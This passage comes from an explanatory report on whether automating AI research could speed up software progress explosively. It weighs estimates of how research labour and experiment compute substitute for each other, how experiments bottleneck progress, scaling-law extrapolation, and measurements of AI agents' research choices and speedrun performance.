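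Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, make a similar argument with three imaginary companies that use the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the best people today, and 50 years. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. They reason that if removing labour slows progress that much, adding labour should speed it up about as much. They expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

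When inputs are complementary, a large cut to one input slows output much more than an equally large increase speeds it up. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves mention a wheat farm, which would lose most of its harvest with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. At ρ = −0.4, with inputs initially balanced, cutting research labour to a hundredth makes research 26 times slower, while a hundredfold increase makes it only 3.9 times faster. Someone who accepts Epoch AI's number should therefore also expect SlowCorp to do badly.

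Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's companies happen to be at such a turning point. Companies have a reason to balance hiring people against buying chips, since they can spend on whichever adds more progress per dollar. But they cannot hire people who think 50 times faster, so they may never have found out how much that would help.

History is a better argument against a low ρ. The comment about Bob estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, either labour would have been almost useless in 2012 for lack of compute, or labour would be so scarce now that more chips would add almost nothing. Companies would also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as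 computing gets cheaper, but they do not appear to be.

Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula and said that anyone using that formula should choose a ρ above −0.2. But a lower value could be right if the second input is the number of frontier-scale experiments instead of compute. That number has probably stayed level or fallen a little as training runs have grown. Labour may have grown tenfold over the past decade, after allowing for duplicated effort and declining quality. Experiments would then have become scarcer relative to labour without stopping progress, and companies would have to keep buying chips just to run the same number of experiments.

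A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* defends the same position. If chips had multiplied but nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the extra compute might well have stopped helping. The historical argument therefore doesn't settle whether AI research needs large experiments.

### Waiting for results

Unlimited researchers would also have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a project consists of ten experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If each takes a week to prepare and two weeks to run, the project takes 30 weeks. If researchers could do all the preparation instantly, it would still take 20 weeks, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

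More chips can shorten a run up to a point, after which exchanging data between them takes too much time. A company could also launch the next experiments before it knows the result of the current one, but it would have to cover every possible outcome. If each experiment has two possible outcomes that call for different next steps, running five steps at once takes 31 experiments instead of 5, which may be more than a fixed stock of chips can run at the same time.

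Davidson acknowledged in the comments that the growth in compute since AlexNet does not answer this objection, because the constraint is how many experiments can be run one after another in a given time. To illustrate it, he gave a formula in which more effort at first speeds up progress almost proportionally and later hardly at all. He does not believe that returns fall so steeply, because the same pattern in other sciences would make expanding research pointless beyond a certain size, which has never happened. He also expects abundant labour to make experiments better and faster, but accepts that waiting for experiments will slow progress to some extent.

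Longer experiments slow progress more because researchers must wait for each result before using it to plan the next experiment. A company can run 24 one-hour tests one after another in a day, but at most 26 two-week runs in a year, however many researchers it has. Greenblatt and Lifland ask their readers to ignore any advantage or difficulty that comes from the length of a run, so their 20-fold estimate does not account for this limit.

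### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy had the skills of the person it replaced and thought 30 times as fast, so research labour rose 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough extra compute to run the copies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) summarises the researchers' answers as progress becoming 2 to 20 times faster, with great uncertainty.

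The interviewers asked how much faster one of the researcher's past projects would have gone, and how long several years' worth of normal AI progress would take.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Time needed for normal progress | Implied overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 10 in 4 to 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 times |
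| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Most of them said the main bottleneck was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up.

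The researchers gave very different estimates of the compute that better research could save. One estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5 per cent, while another estimated tenfold. One researcher warned that some methods work only in large models. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2. Estimates of the speed-up from eliminating all bugs, counting experiments that test a misguided question as bugs, ranged from 5 per cent to fivefold.

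For 900 times the labour and equal weights, the CES formula gives a speed-up of 4.8 at ρ = −0.4, 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 30 at ρ = 0. The interviewees' range includes both Epoch AI's value and the lower end of Davidson's. The comparison is rough because the interviewees estimated the pace of AI progress overall, including the part that comes from more compute. If labour does not speed up that part, software would have to improve faster than their overall estimates imply.

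Five guesses are not enough to tell which of these values of ρ is right. The interviewers found the researchers through their own professional contacts, and Forethought thinks they best represent people who expect AI to advance relatively quickly. None of them had seen a company with 900 times the usual research labour. They knew much more about what was slowing their own projects in early 2024, and most of them agreed about it.

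## The first estimate from AI companies: Whitfill and Wu

AI companies' yearly spending on researchers and chips can be used to estimate σ. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying so much more of it that its share of research spending rose, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu applied this reasoning to four companies and produced the first estimates of σ for AI research. They got 2.58 when they counted compute and −0.10 when they counted large experiments.

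### When growth becomes explosive

Their model begins on the day an AI system can do everything a human AI researcher does. Running one copy takes c units of inference compute at first, and better software lets the same chips run more copies. A company with H human researchers and K_inf units of inference compute then has total research labour of

L = H + A × K_inf/c

where A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at the start. The number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed, and only A changes.

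Growth is explosive if A would reach infinity at a finite date. This happens when the speed of progress, Ȧ, eventually grows as A^p with p above 1. In the progress equation, Ȧ = θA^φF^λ, the difficulty of finding ideas contributes φ to p. The rest of p depends on how fast research effort, F, grows as the number of AI researchers increases.

If σ is below 1, F approaches its ceiling and stops growing, so p equals φ. If σ is 1, F equals K^γ × L^(1−γ). L eventually grows in proportion to A, so F grows as A^(1−γ), which adds (1−γ)λ to the exponent. If σ is above 1, labour can raise research effort without more compute, so F eventually grows in proportion to A, which adds λ to the exponent. The last column of the table gives p for φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

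| σ | Condition for explosive growth | p in the example |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.9 |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3 |

When σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1, because once AI researchers are abundant, adding another million changes almost nothing. This condition is demanding because, with φ that high, a fixed team of people with a fixed stock of chips would set off an explosion without any AI researchers. But in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, φ is well below 1 and steady progress has needed ever more research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

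When φ is below 1, the condition for σ above 1 is equivalent to returns to research, r, exceeding 1. At σ = 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if compute and labour have equal weights and 3 if compute's weight is two-thirds. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the two-thirds figure and finds that all its estimates of returns then fall below the critical value, so even a σ of exactly 1 may be too low for an explosion.

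These conditions apply to the long run. If σ is a little below 1, progress can still accelerate for a while. The value of σ may also change over time. Whitfill suggested in a forum discussion of the paper that progress might take off and then fizzle once σ had fallen below 1.

In the same discussion, Davidson raised a bigger problem with the conditions, arguing that better software can reduce the compute needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers. If it reduces both at the same rate, the two inputs to F grow together, F grows in proportion to A whatever σ is, and growth is explosive whenever φ + λ is above 1. Whitfill accepted this and said it had changed his mind about how much σ matters. But experiments consist largely of training models, while AI researchers need compute to run trained models, and software may not improve training and running equally. If σ is below 1 and the compute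 needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher, experiments still limit how fast F grows.

### Working back from purchases to σ

The companies also train models for release and serve customers. Whitfill and Wu therefore split each company's decision in two. The company first chooses how much research effort it wants, then buys that effort as cheaply as it can. They need only the second choice to estimate σ. They also assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, so L equals human staff, H.

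The cheapest mix follows the equation for K/L in the first section of this reference. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r_K)

Here K is experiment compute, w is the wage and r_K is the price of compute. σ is the slope of the line, so one can estimate it by plotting compute per worker against the ratio of wages to compute prices. Each company gets its own constant, which removes lasting differences between companies.

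In this version, a researcher in 2024 needs no more compute to test an idea than a researcher in 2014 did. But if ideas have to work in the largest models, the tests must grow with the models. The second version therefore replaces compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can afford:

E = x × K/T

T is training compute. A company with as much experiment compute as training compute can repeat its largest training effort once. If it can learn the same from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand experiments. Better software does not raise E, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and for the model they imitate by the same factor.

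One such experiment costs r_K × T/x, so its price rises when models grow faster than computing gets cheaper. Putting E and its price into the cost-minimising equation gives

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r_K) + (1 − σ) × ln T

The only new variable is training compute. As long as x stays fixed, its value has no effect on the estimate of σ.

### Where the numbers came from

The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Those periods add up to 25 firm-years, although the paper's tables report 27. None of the companies publishes all the data the equations require.

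| Variable | How Whitfill and Wu obtained it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes product and operations staff |
| Wages | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Many are guesses from salaries, which they assume are 40 per cent of total pay |
| Price of compute | Epoch AI's data on rental rates for the chips each company probably used, per unit of computation | The mix of chips is partly a guess, and companies own many of their chips |
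| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by company and year | In years without a major release, it repeats the previous year's figure |
| Experiment compute | One-third of training compute, for every company and year | The ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |

The estimated levels of experiment compute are sometimes far off. One forum commenter calculated that the method puts OpenAI's experiment compute at about $30 million, though the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Whitfill replied that an error of the same proportion in every year changes only the constant, not the slope. That is correct, provided the error did not grow or shrink as compute got cheaper. He added that the discrepancy should still make people less certain of the estimates.

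### Two answers from the same spending

The table gives the main results and the paper's checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
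| Local wages used to predict pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the estimate in the first column implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The estimate in the second implies that experiments and labour are almost perfect complements, so more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

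Standard errors based on only four companies tend to be too small. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger ones, 0.66 and 0.42, by adding random errors to each variable according to how unreliable they thought it was. These give 95 per cent ranges of about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for experiments. Neither range includes 1, so noise of this kind cannot explain why the two versions disagree.

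The disagreement arises because the price of compute falls while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rises. In a hypothetical company, wages stay constant while the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was. The company's training compute and experiment compute each grow 1,000-fold, and it employs 2.5 times as many people, so each worker has 400 times as much compute. But a frontier-scale experiment also uses 1,000 times as much compute as before, so the company can run only as many as it used to, and each costs 100 times as much.

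| Input | Price relative to wages | Amount per worker | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | a tenth | 400 times as much | 2.6 |
| Frontier-scale experiments | 100 times as high | 2.5 times less | 0.2 |

Compute's share of the budget has risen, but we can't tell from the budget alone whether the company was buying raw compute or experiments. If it was buying raw compute, it shifted its spending towards the input that got cheaper, as we would expect if the inputs were substitutes. If it was buying experiments, it kept paying for an input that became much more expensive, as we would expect if they were complements.

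The last row of the paper's checks gives an estimate of 0.89, which is on the other side of 1 from 2.58. That difference matters more than the appendix suggests when it describes the estimates as "qualitatively similar". The figure of 0.89 matches one that Whitfill had calculated in the forum discussion, after accepting that better software makes experiments cheaper. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, which means the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental rates. Since purchases are the same but the fall in price is larger, the estimated response to price is weaker.

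However, his equation makes only half of the correction. If software doubles what a chip can do, each unit of useful compute costs half as much, but the company also has twice as many units. Efficiency therefore belongs on both sides:

ln(A × K/H) = constant + σ × ln(A × w/r_K)

The forum version includes A only on the right-hand side of the regression. In the original regression, compute per worker rose 2.58 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in w/r_K. For the estimate to drop to 0.89, efficiency must have risen by about 1.89 per cent for the same rise, since 2.58/(1 + 1.89) is 0.89. Adding 1.89 to the numerator as well gives 4.47/2.89, or about 1.5. This rough calculation treats all the series as steady trends, so the exact figure could differ, but the full correction probably leaves the raw-compute estimate above 1.

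### A number of experiments that never changes

The frontier-scale version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute at one-third of training compute everywhere, so K/T is always one-third and the number of experiments, E, never changes. The regression therefore has, in effect, no data on one of the two inputs whose relationship it is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

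Replacing K with T/3 puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Moving it all to one side leaves an equation for staff:

ln H = constant − σ × ln(w/r_K) + σ × ln T

The second regression estimates how headcount responds to wages, compute prices and the size of training runs. An estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed about 0.1 per cent more people when wages rose by 1 per cent relative to compute prices.

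σ appears twice in this equation, and the two should agree. The regression does not force them to, and the paper reports only the one attached to w/r_K. If that one is close to zero, relative prices explain almost none of the growth in staff, and the regression has to attribute most of it to training compute. The other σ would then be clearly positive, which contradicts the first.

The same contradiction is visible without a regression. If experiments and researchers were perfect complements, a company that could run the same number of experiments every year would have no use for additional researchers. Yet these companies kept hiring. Some of the new employees may have worked on products or sales, since PitchBook's headcounts do not separate these roles from research. But if the companies did add researchers, either the number of experiments grew or additional researchers are useful even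 without more experiments.

Errors in the data on training compute could also push the second estimate towards zero or below. If Epoch AI's figure for one year is too high, the figure for experiment compute is too high in the same proportion, so training and experiment compute appear to move together more closely than they do. The regression then attributes too much of the rise in compute per worker to training compute and too little to relative prices. In the imaginary company, if the regression attributed the entire 1,000-fold rise in experiment compute to training compute, only the growth in staff would be left for relative prices to explain. A 2.5-fold rise in staff alongside a tenfold rise in w/r_K would give a σ of −0.4, although nothing about the company's technology implies such a value.

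In the forum version of their paper, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the frontier-scale result. They argued that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but they said this reasoning was far from conclusive. It is weaker still because experiment compute was copied from training compute, so shared errors would change the estimate even if raw compute were the right input. The later paper gives arguments for both versions and does not choose between them.

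Better data on how companies split their compute could change either result. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is very different from a ratio of one to three. The estimate of σ depends on the ratio's trend, not its level. If the ratio of experiment to training compute doubled for every tenfold rise in w/r_K, the correct raw-compute estimate would be 0.3 higher. In the frontier-scale version, data on such changes would be the first real information about the number of experiments.

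### Pay, hiring and what caused what

Both regressions assume that companies can buy as much labour and compute as they like at the measured prices. A forum commenter doubted this because of Anthropic's spending. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If those guesses are right, a 1 per cent increase in researchers is about 2.5 times as valuable as a 1 per cent increase in chips. In the simplest model, with σ = 1, Anthropic should then spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter thought it spent only 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of what the model predicts.

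Whitfill replied that the best available figures were for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That 0.7 ratio of salaries to compute reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5, if the commenter's guesses about output are right and apply to OpenAI too.

The commenter suggested several reasons why measured prices might be misleading. One was that employees receive much of their pay in shares, whose value had grown by a factor of hundreds since 2017. Using salaries doesn't bias the estimate if they remain a constant fraction of total pay, but if shares became a larger part of it, labour costs rose faster than the data show. Suppose total pay in the imaginary company tripled while salaries stayed flat. The ratio of wages to compute prices would then have risen 30-fold instead of tenfold, and the same 400-fold rise in compute per worker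 would imply a σ of 1.8 instead of 2.6.

The main burden of hiring may also be the time that managers and colleagues spend training newcomers, especially at companies that grow as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Such a company might buy chips because it cannot absorb people any faster. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic as part of a partnership, so Anthropic may not have paid market prices for its chips. Companies might also have bought chips for later use or to serve customers.

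Whitfill agreed that bulk discounts and the cost of expanding quickly could bias σ, particularly if they changed over time. He proposed including the previous year's staff in the regression to account for the difficulty of hiring quickly, and said that data on Nvidia's discounts would help. Neither change would account for chips that a company buys for its customers.

Even perfect price data would not show what caused what. For example, researchers might find a technique that lets each of them make good use of more chips. Companies would then buy more compute per researcher and compete harder to hire, so pay would rise. In the regression, this would look like companies replacing expensive researchers with compute, although the technique caused both changes.

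To avoid this, Whitfill and Wu used general wages for skilled workers near each company to predict the ratio of wages to compute prices, and then related compute per worker to the predicted ratio. The method works if local wages affect a company's compute per worker only through what it has to pay. The results, 2.77 and 0.13, barely differ from the originals. But local wages predict the price ratio only weakly in the frontier-scale version, where the usual test of strength gives 9.9, just below the customary minimum of 10. An investment boom could also raise both local wages and chip purchases, and the method would then not remove the bias.

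A change in the value of compute itself is harder to rule out. During these years companies learned that larger models trained on more data worked much better, which gave them a reason to buy chips regardless of what they paid researchers. In the CES formula this would be a rise in compute's weight, γ, which the regressions treat as constant. If σ were 1 and γ rose from 5 to 68 per cent, a tenfold rise in w/r_K would raise compute per worker 400-fold. A σ of 2.6 with constant γ would give the same increase. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using data from four companies whose compute, pay and model sizes all grew over the same decade.

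Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, still describe experiment compute only as a possible bottleneck. They ask AI companies to publish what fraction of their research spending goes to staff, data, experiment compute and inference compute. These figures would replace the weakest guess in the data, but companies' choices would still reflect everything else that changed over the same years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much each group improves the software. Random assignment would prevent a hiring boom or a new technique from determining who received more compute. The trial would directly measure how much additional compute helps a given group of researchers. To estimate σ, it would also have to vary the amount of labour.

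## Getting more out of a fixed experiment budget

Whitfill and Wu give two estimates of σ because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. That depends partly on how researchers work. A company with plenty of research labour and a fixed stock of chips can test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results, or choose more carefully which ideas to test.

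Suppose a company's budget covers 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to an improvement. If experiments a tenth as large were just as reliable, the company could run 1,000 and find 50 improvements. If its researchers instead became twice as good at picking ideas, ten of the 100 experiments would lead to an improvement. Better picking can raise the number of improvements at most 20-fold, at which point every experiment succeeds, but researchers could also learn to pick ideas that bring larger improvements.

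### Extrapolating from small models

Language models improve with compute in a regular way. A model in training learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Over a wide range, loss follows a scaling law:

loss = floor + a × T^(−b)

T is training compute. The floor is the loss no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The values of a and b depend on the model's design and data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a b of 0.093 for a modern design, so ten times the compute removes only about 19 per cent of the loss above the floor. But researchers can train a few small models of different sizes, fit the curve, and extend it to estimate the loss of a model they haven't trained.

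They can extrapolate a model's settings in the same way. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step of training. The best rate varies with model size, and finding it with full training runs would be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven small sizes, using 5 per cent of the usual data for each trial. They then fitted a curve to the best rates and used it to estimate the best rate for any other size.

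Such curves can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used a scaling law to work out how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Later research traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original tests. The two rules work about equally well at that size, so the tests did not reveal the error. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, a developer following the older rule would have used 3.7 times as much compute as necessary.

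In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite both of these scaling laws as evidence that extrapolation from very small models is already possible. They expect that more research could improve it, but accept that cheap experiments may tell us little about the largest models. They call for more data to settle the question.

### Progress that appears only at large scale

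Gundlach and colleagues studied which inventions had made training more efficient and whether they help small models as much as large ones. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, a design that transformers replaced after 2017. They also removed later refinements from a modern transformer, separately and together. Their models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million.

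In the smallest comparison, all the inventions tested, including the transformer, together reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the effects partly overlap. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Its scaling exponent b was 0.093, against 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the advantage. Most of the later refinements helped by about the same factor at every size.

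Extending these curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives a very different total.

| Change | Reduction in compute needed at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Inventions that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. For someone training with about a millionth of the compute, the total gain could be only 20-fold. The scale-dependent share may exceed 88 per cent, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, save a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold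 at large scale, both rising with compute.

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The 2023 models used tens of thousands of times more compute than the largest run in the experiments. If the difference between the two values of b were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at the small end. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

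A company that tested only small models to save compute would still have found the transformer ahead of the LSTM, but it would have greatly underestimated the transformer's value. It could also discard an idea that is worse than existing methods in small models but better in large ones. If the fitted curves are extended to smaller amounts of compute, LSTMs and transformers tie at roughly 10^13 operations, about a hundredth of the compute in the smallest comparison, and the LSTM does better below that.

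Researchers can reduce this risk by testing each idea at several sizes and comparing slopes. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight graphics processors. That result would have justified a larger test, but an experiment of that size would not be enough to rank twenty ideas with similar slopes, because small errors in the slope become large errors after a long extrapolation.

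Scale-dependence is also a reason to lower estimates of r, the returns to research. Chan and colleagues, citing the transformer as an example, conclude that with a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than estimates based on historical data.

One reply is that researchers found methods suited to large models because they were looking for such methods. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a method that would become useful at the next scale was worth more than one that saved a constant 30 per cent of compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of methods, and they might find more than the past decade's record suggests. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it because compute kept growing throughout that period.

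Forethought argues that methods that are invisible at one scale may become obvious at the next. At a large enough scale, for example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM. A company with today's chips can already run much larger experiments than the researchers who invented the transformer could, and there may be many or few discoveries to make at that scale without any further growth. Forethought concludes that this dependence on scale could raise or lower a forecast of progress with fixed compute.

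### Research taste

A company can also try to learn more from each experiment. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, represents this ability as research taste, the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results. The model separates taste from coding labour, which prepares experiments to run on the available compute. As AI systems take over the coding, compute becomes the limit and further improvements in coding matter less and less. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it helps even when the number of experiments cannot grow.

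Suppose that coding and compute combine with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. Unlimited coding then raises the number of experiments at most 5.7-fold. If better taste also makes each experiment ten times as valuable, research effort rises another tenfold without any more chips. The 5.7-fold ceiling applies only to coding, so the forecast depends mainly on how far taste can improve.

In the model, progress can accelerate through taste alone, because AI systems with better taste make faster progress, which produces systems with still better taste. Whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last depends on three quantities: how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI systems' taste improves as AI advances, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With median values, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. If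 the first took six months, five doublings would take almost four years. In 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 per cent each takes less than 70 per cent as long as the last. If each took exactly 70 per cent as long, the same five doublings would take about 17 months.

These percentages reflect the forecasters' uncertainty more than any measurement. To estimate how fast taste improves, the forecasters used the speed at which AI systems had passed through the human range on other tasks, and they call many of the model's values intuitive guesses. An earlier version of the model counted only labour as an input to software progress, and adding experiment compute delayed its forecast of superhuman coding by about a year. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks the new version may predict progress that is too slow after full automation, partly because a company with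 vast amounts of labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

### Can AI systems choose the next step?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) directly compares AI and human research choices. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with its AI system, Claude, on open-ended problems, such as finding why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, Anthropic identified a moment when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

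Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so these results do not show that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers in general. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. With win rates of 64 and 20 per cent, a model would win half of all comparisons only if the researcher had chosen badly in more than two-thirds of them.

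The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, since both models faced the same cases. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, and a judge from the same model family may share their preferences. The comparison also doesn't measure how much compute a better choice would have saved, so avoiding a ten-minute detour counts as much as avoiding a week of wasted experiments.

AI systems have also chosen whole series of experiments. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents, copies that work through many steps on their own, looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about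 $18,000 of compute. But their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so even with well-chosen small experiments, the company still had to find out what worked at full scale.

### A contest with very cheap experiments

In July 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

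METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to estimate how much labour it takes to make training faster. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In interviews, two leading contestants estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8 per cent in total. METR combined such interviews with a language model's estimates of the work behind each record, and estimated that each further 1 per cent cut took about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour.

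It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be statistical noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, with a speed-up of about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a speed-up of about 4 per cent.

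The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some changes were too closely fitted to the exact target, and the maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

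People and agents spent their budgets very differently. The two contestants each used $3,000 to $4,000 of compute across all their records, or roughly $170 to $500 per record, compared with about $3,500 worth of their time. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs, so the agents were not replacing experiments with careful thought. But METR had given the agents constant access to 32 processors, which left them little reason to economise. METR thinks a better set-up would be much cheaper, but doubts that it would have led the agents to much larger improvements.

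The size of a speedup also depends on how much the starting program has already been optimised. Anthropic reports that, in a separate test, Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast. That program had plenty of room for improvement, whereas contestants had been optimising the speedrun for almost two years. Research at leading AI companies is probably more like the speedrun in this respect.

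Results from human contestants give some support to the idea that researchers can make progress without growing compute. From January 2025 to April 2026, contestants cut training time by 57 per cent on the same hardware, mostly with original ideas, and the labour needed for each 1 per cent reduction stayed about the same. One contestant told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. But contestants could test an idea on the actual target in a few minutes, so they never had to guess whether a result from a small model would hold for a large one.

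Some research on frontier models is similarly cheap to check, including ways to run a finished model more efficiently. Agents that improve at the speedrun may soon be useful for this work. But METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it knows whether a new way of training the largest models works. Small contests can still produce ideas that work elsewhere. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, came from the speedrun and has since spread widely. However, people invented Muon, and the speedrun's maintainer judged the agents' changes less useful for other models.

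## Eight times more code at Anthropic: how much faster does research go?

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, or added to its shared codebase, in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed level for four years until 2025.

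Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic also considers somewhat too high. Even an accurate figure for code output would not show how much faster research goes, because researchers also have to decide what to test and work out what the results mean.

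### From code to research output

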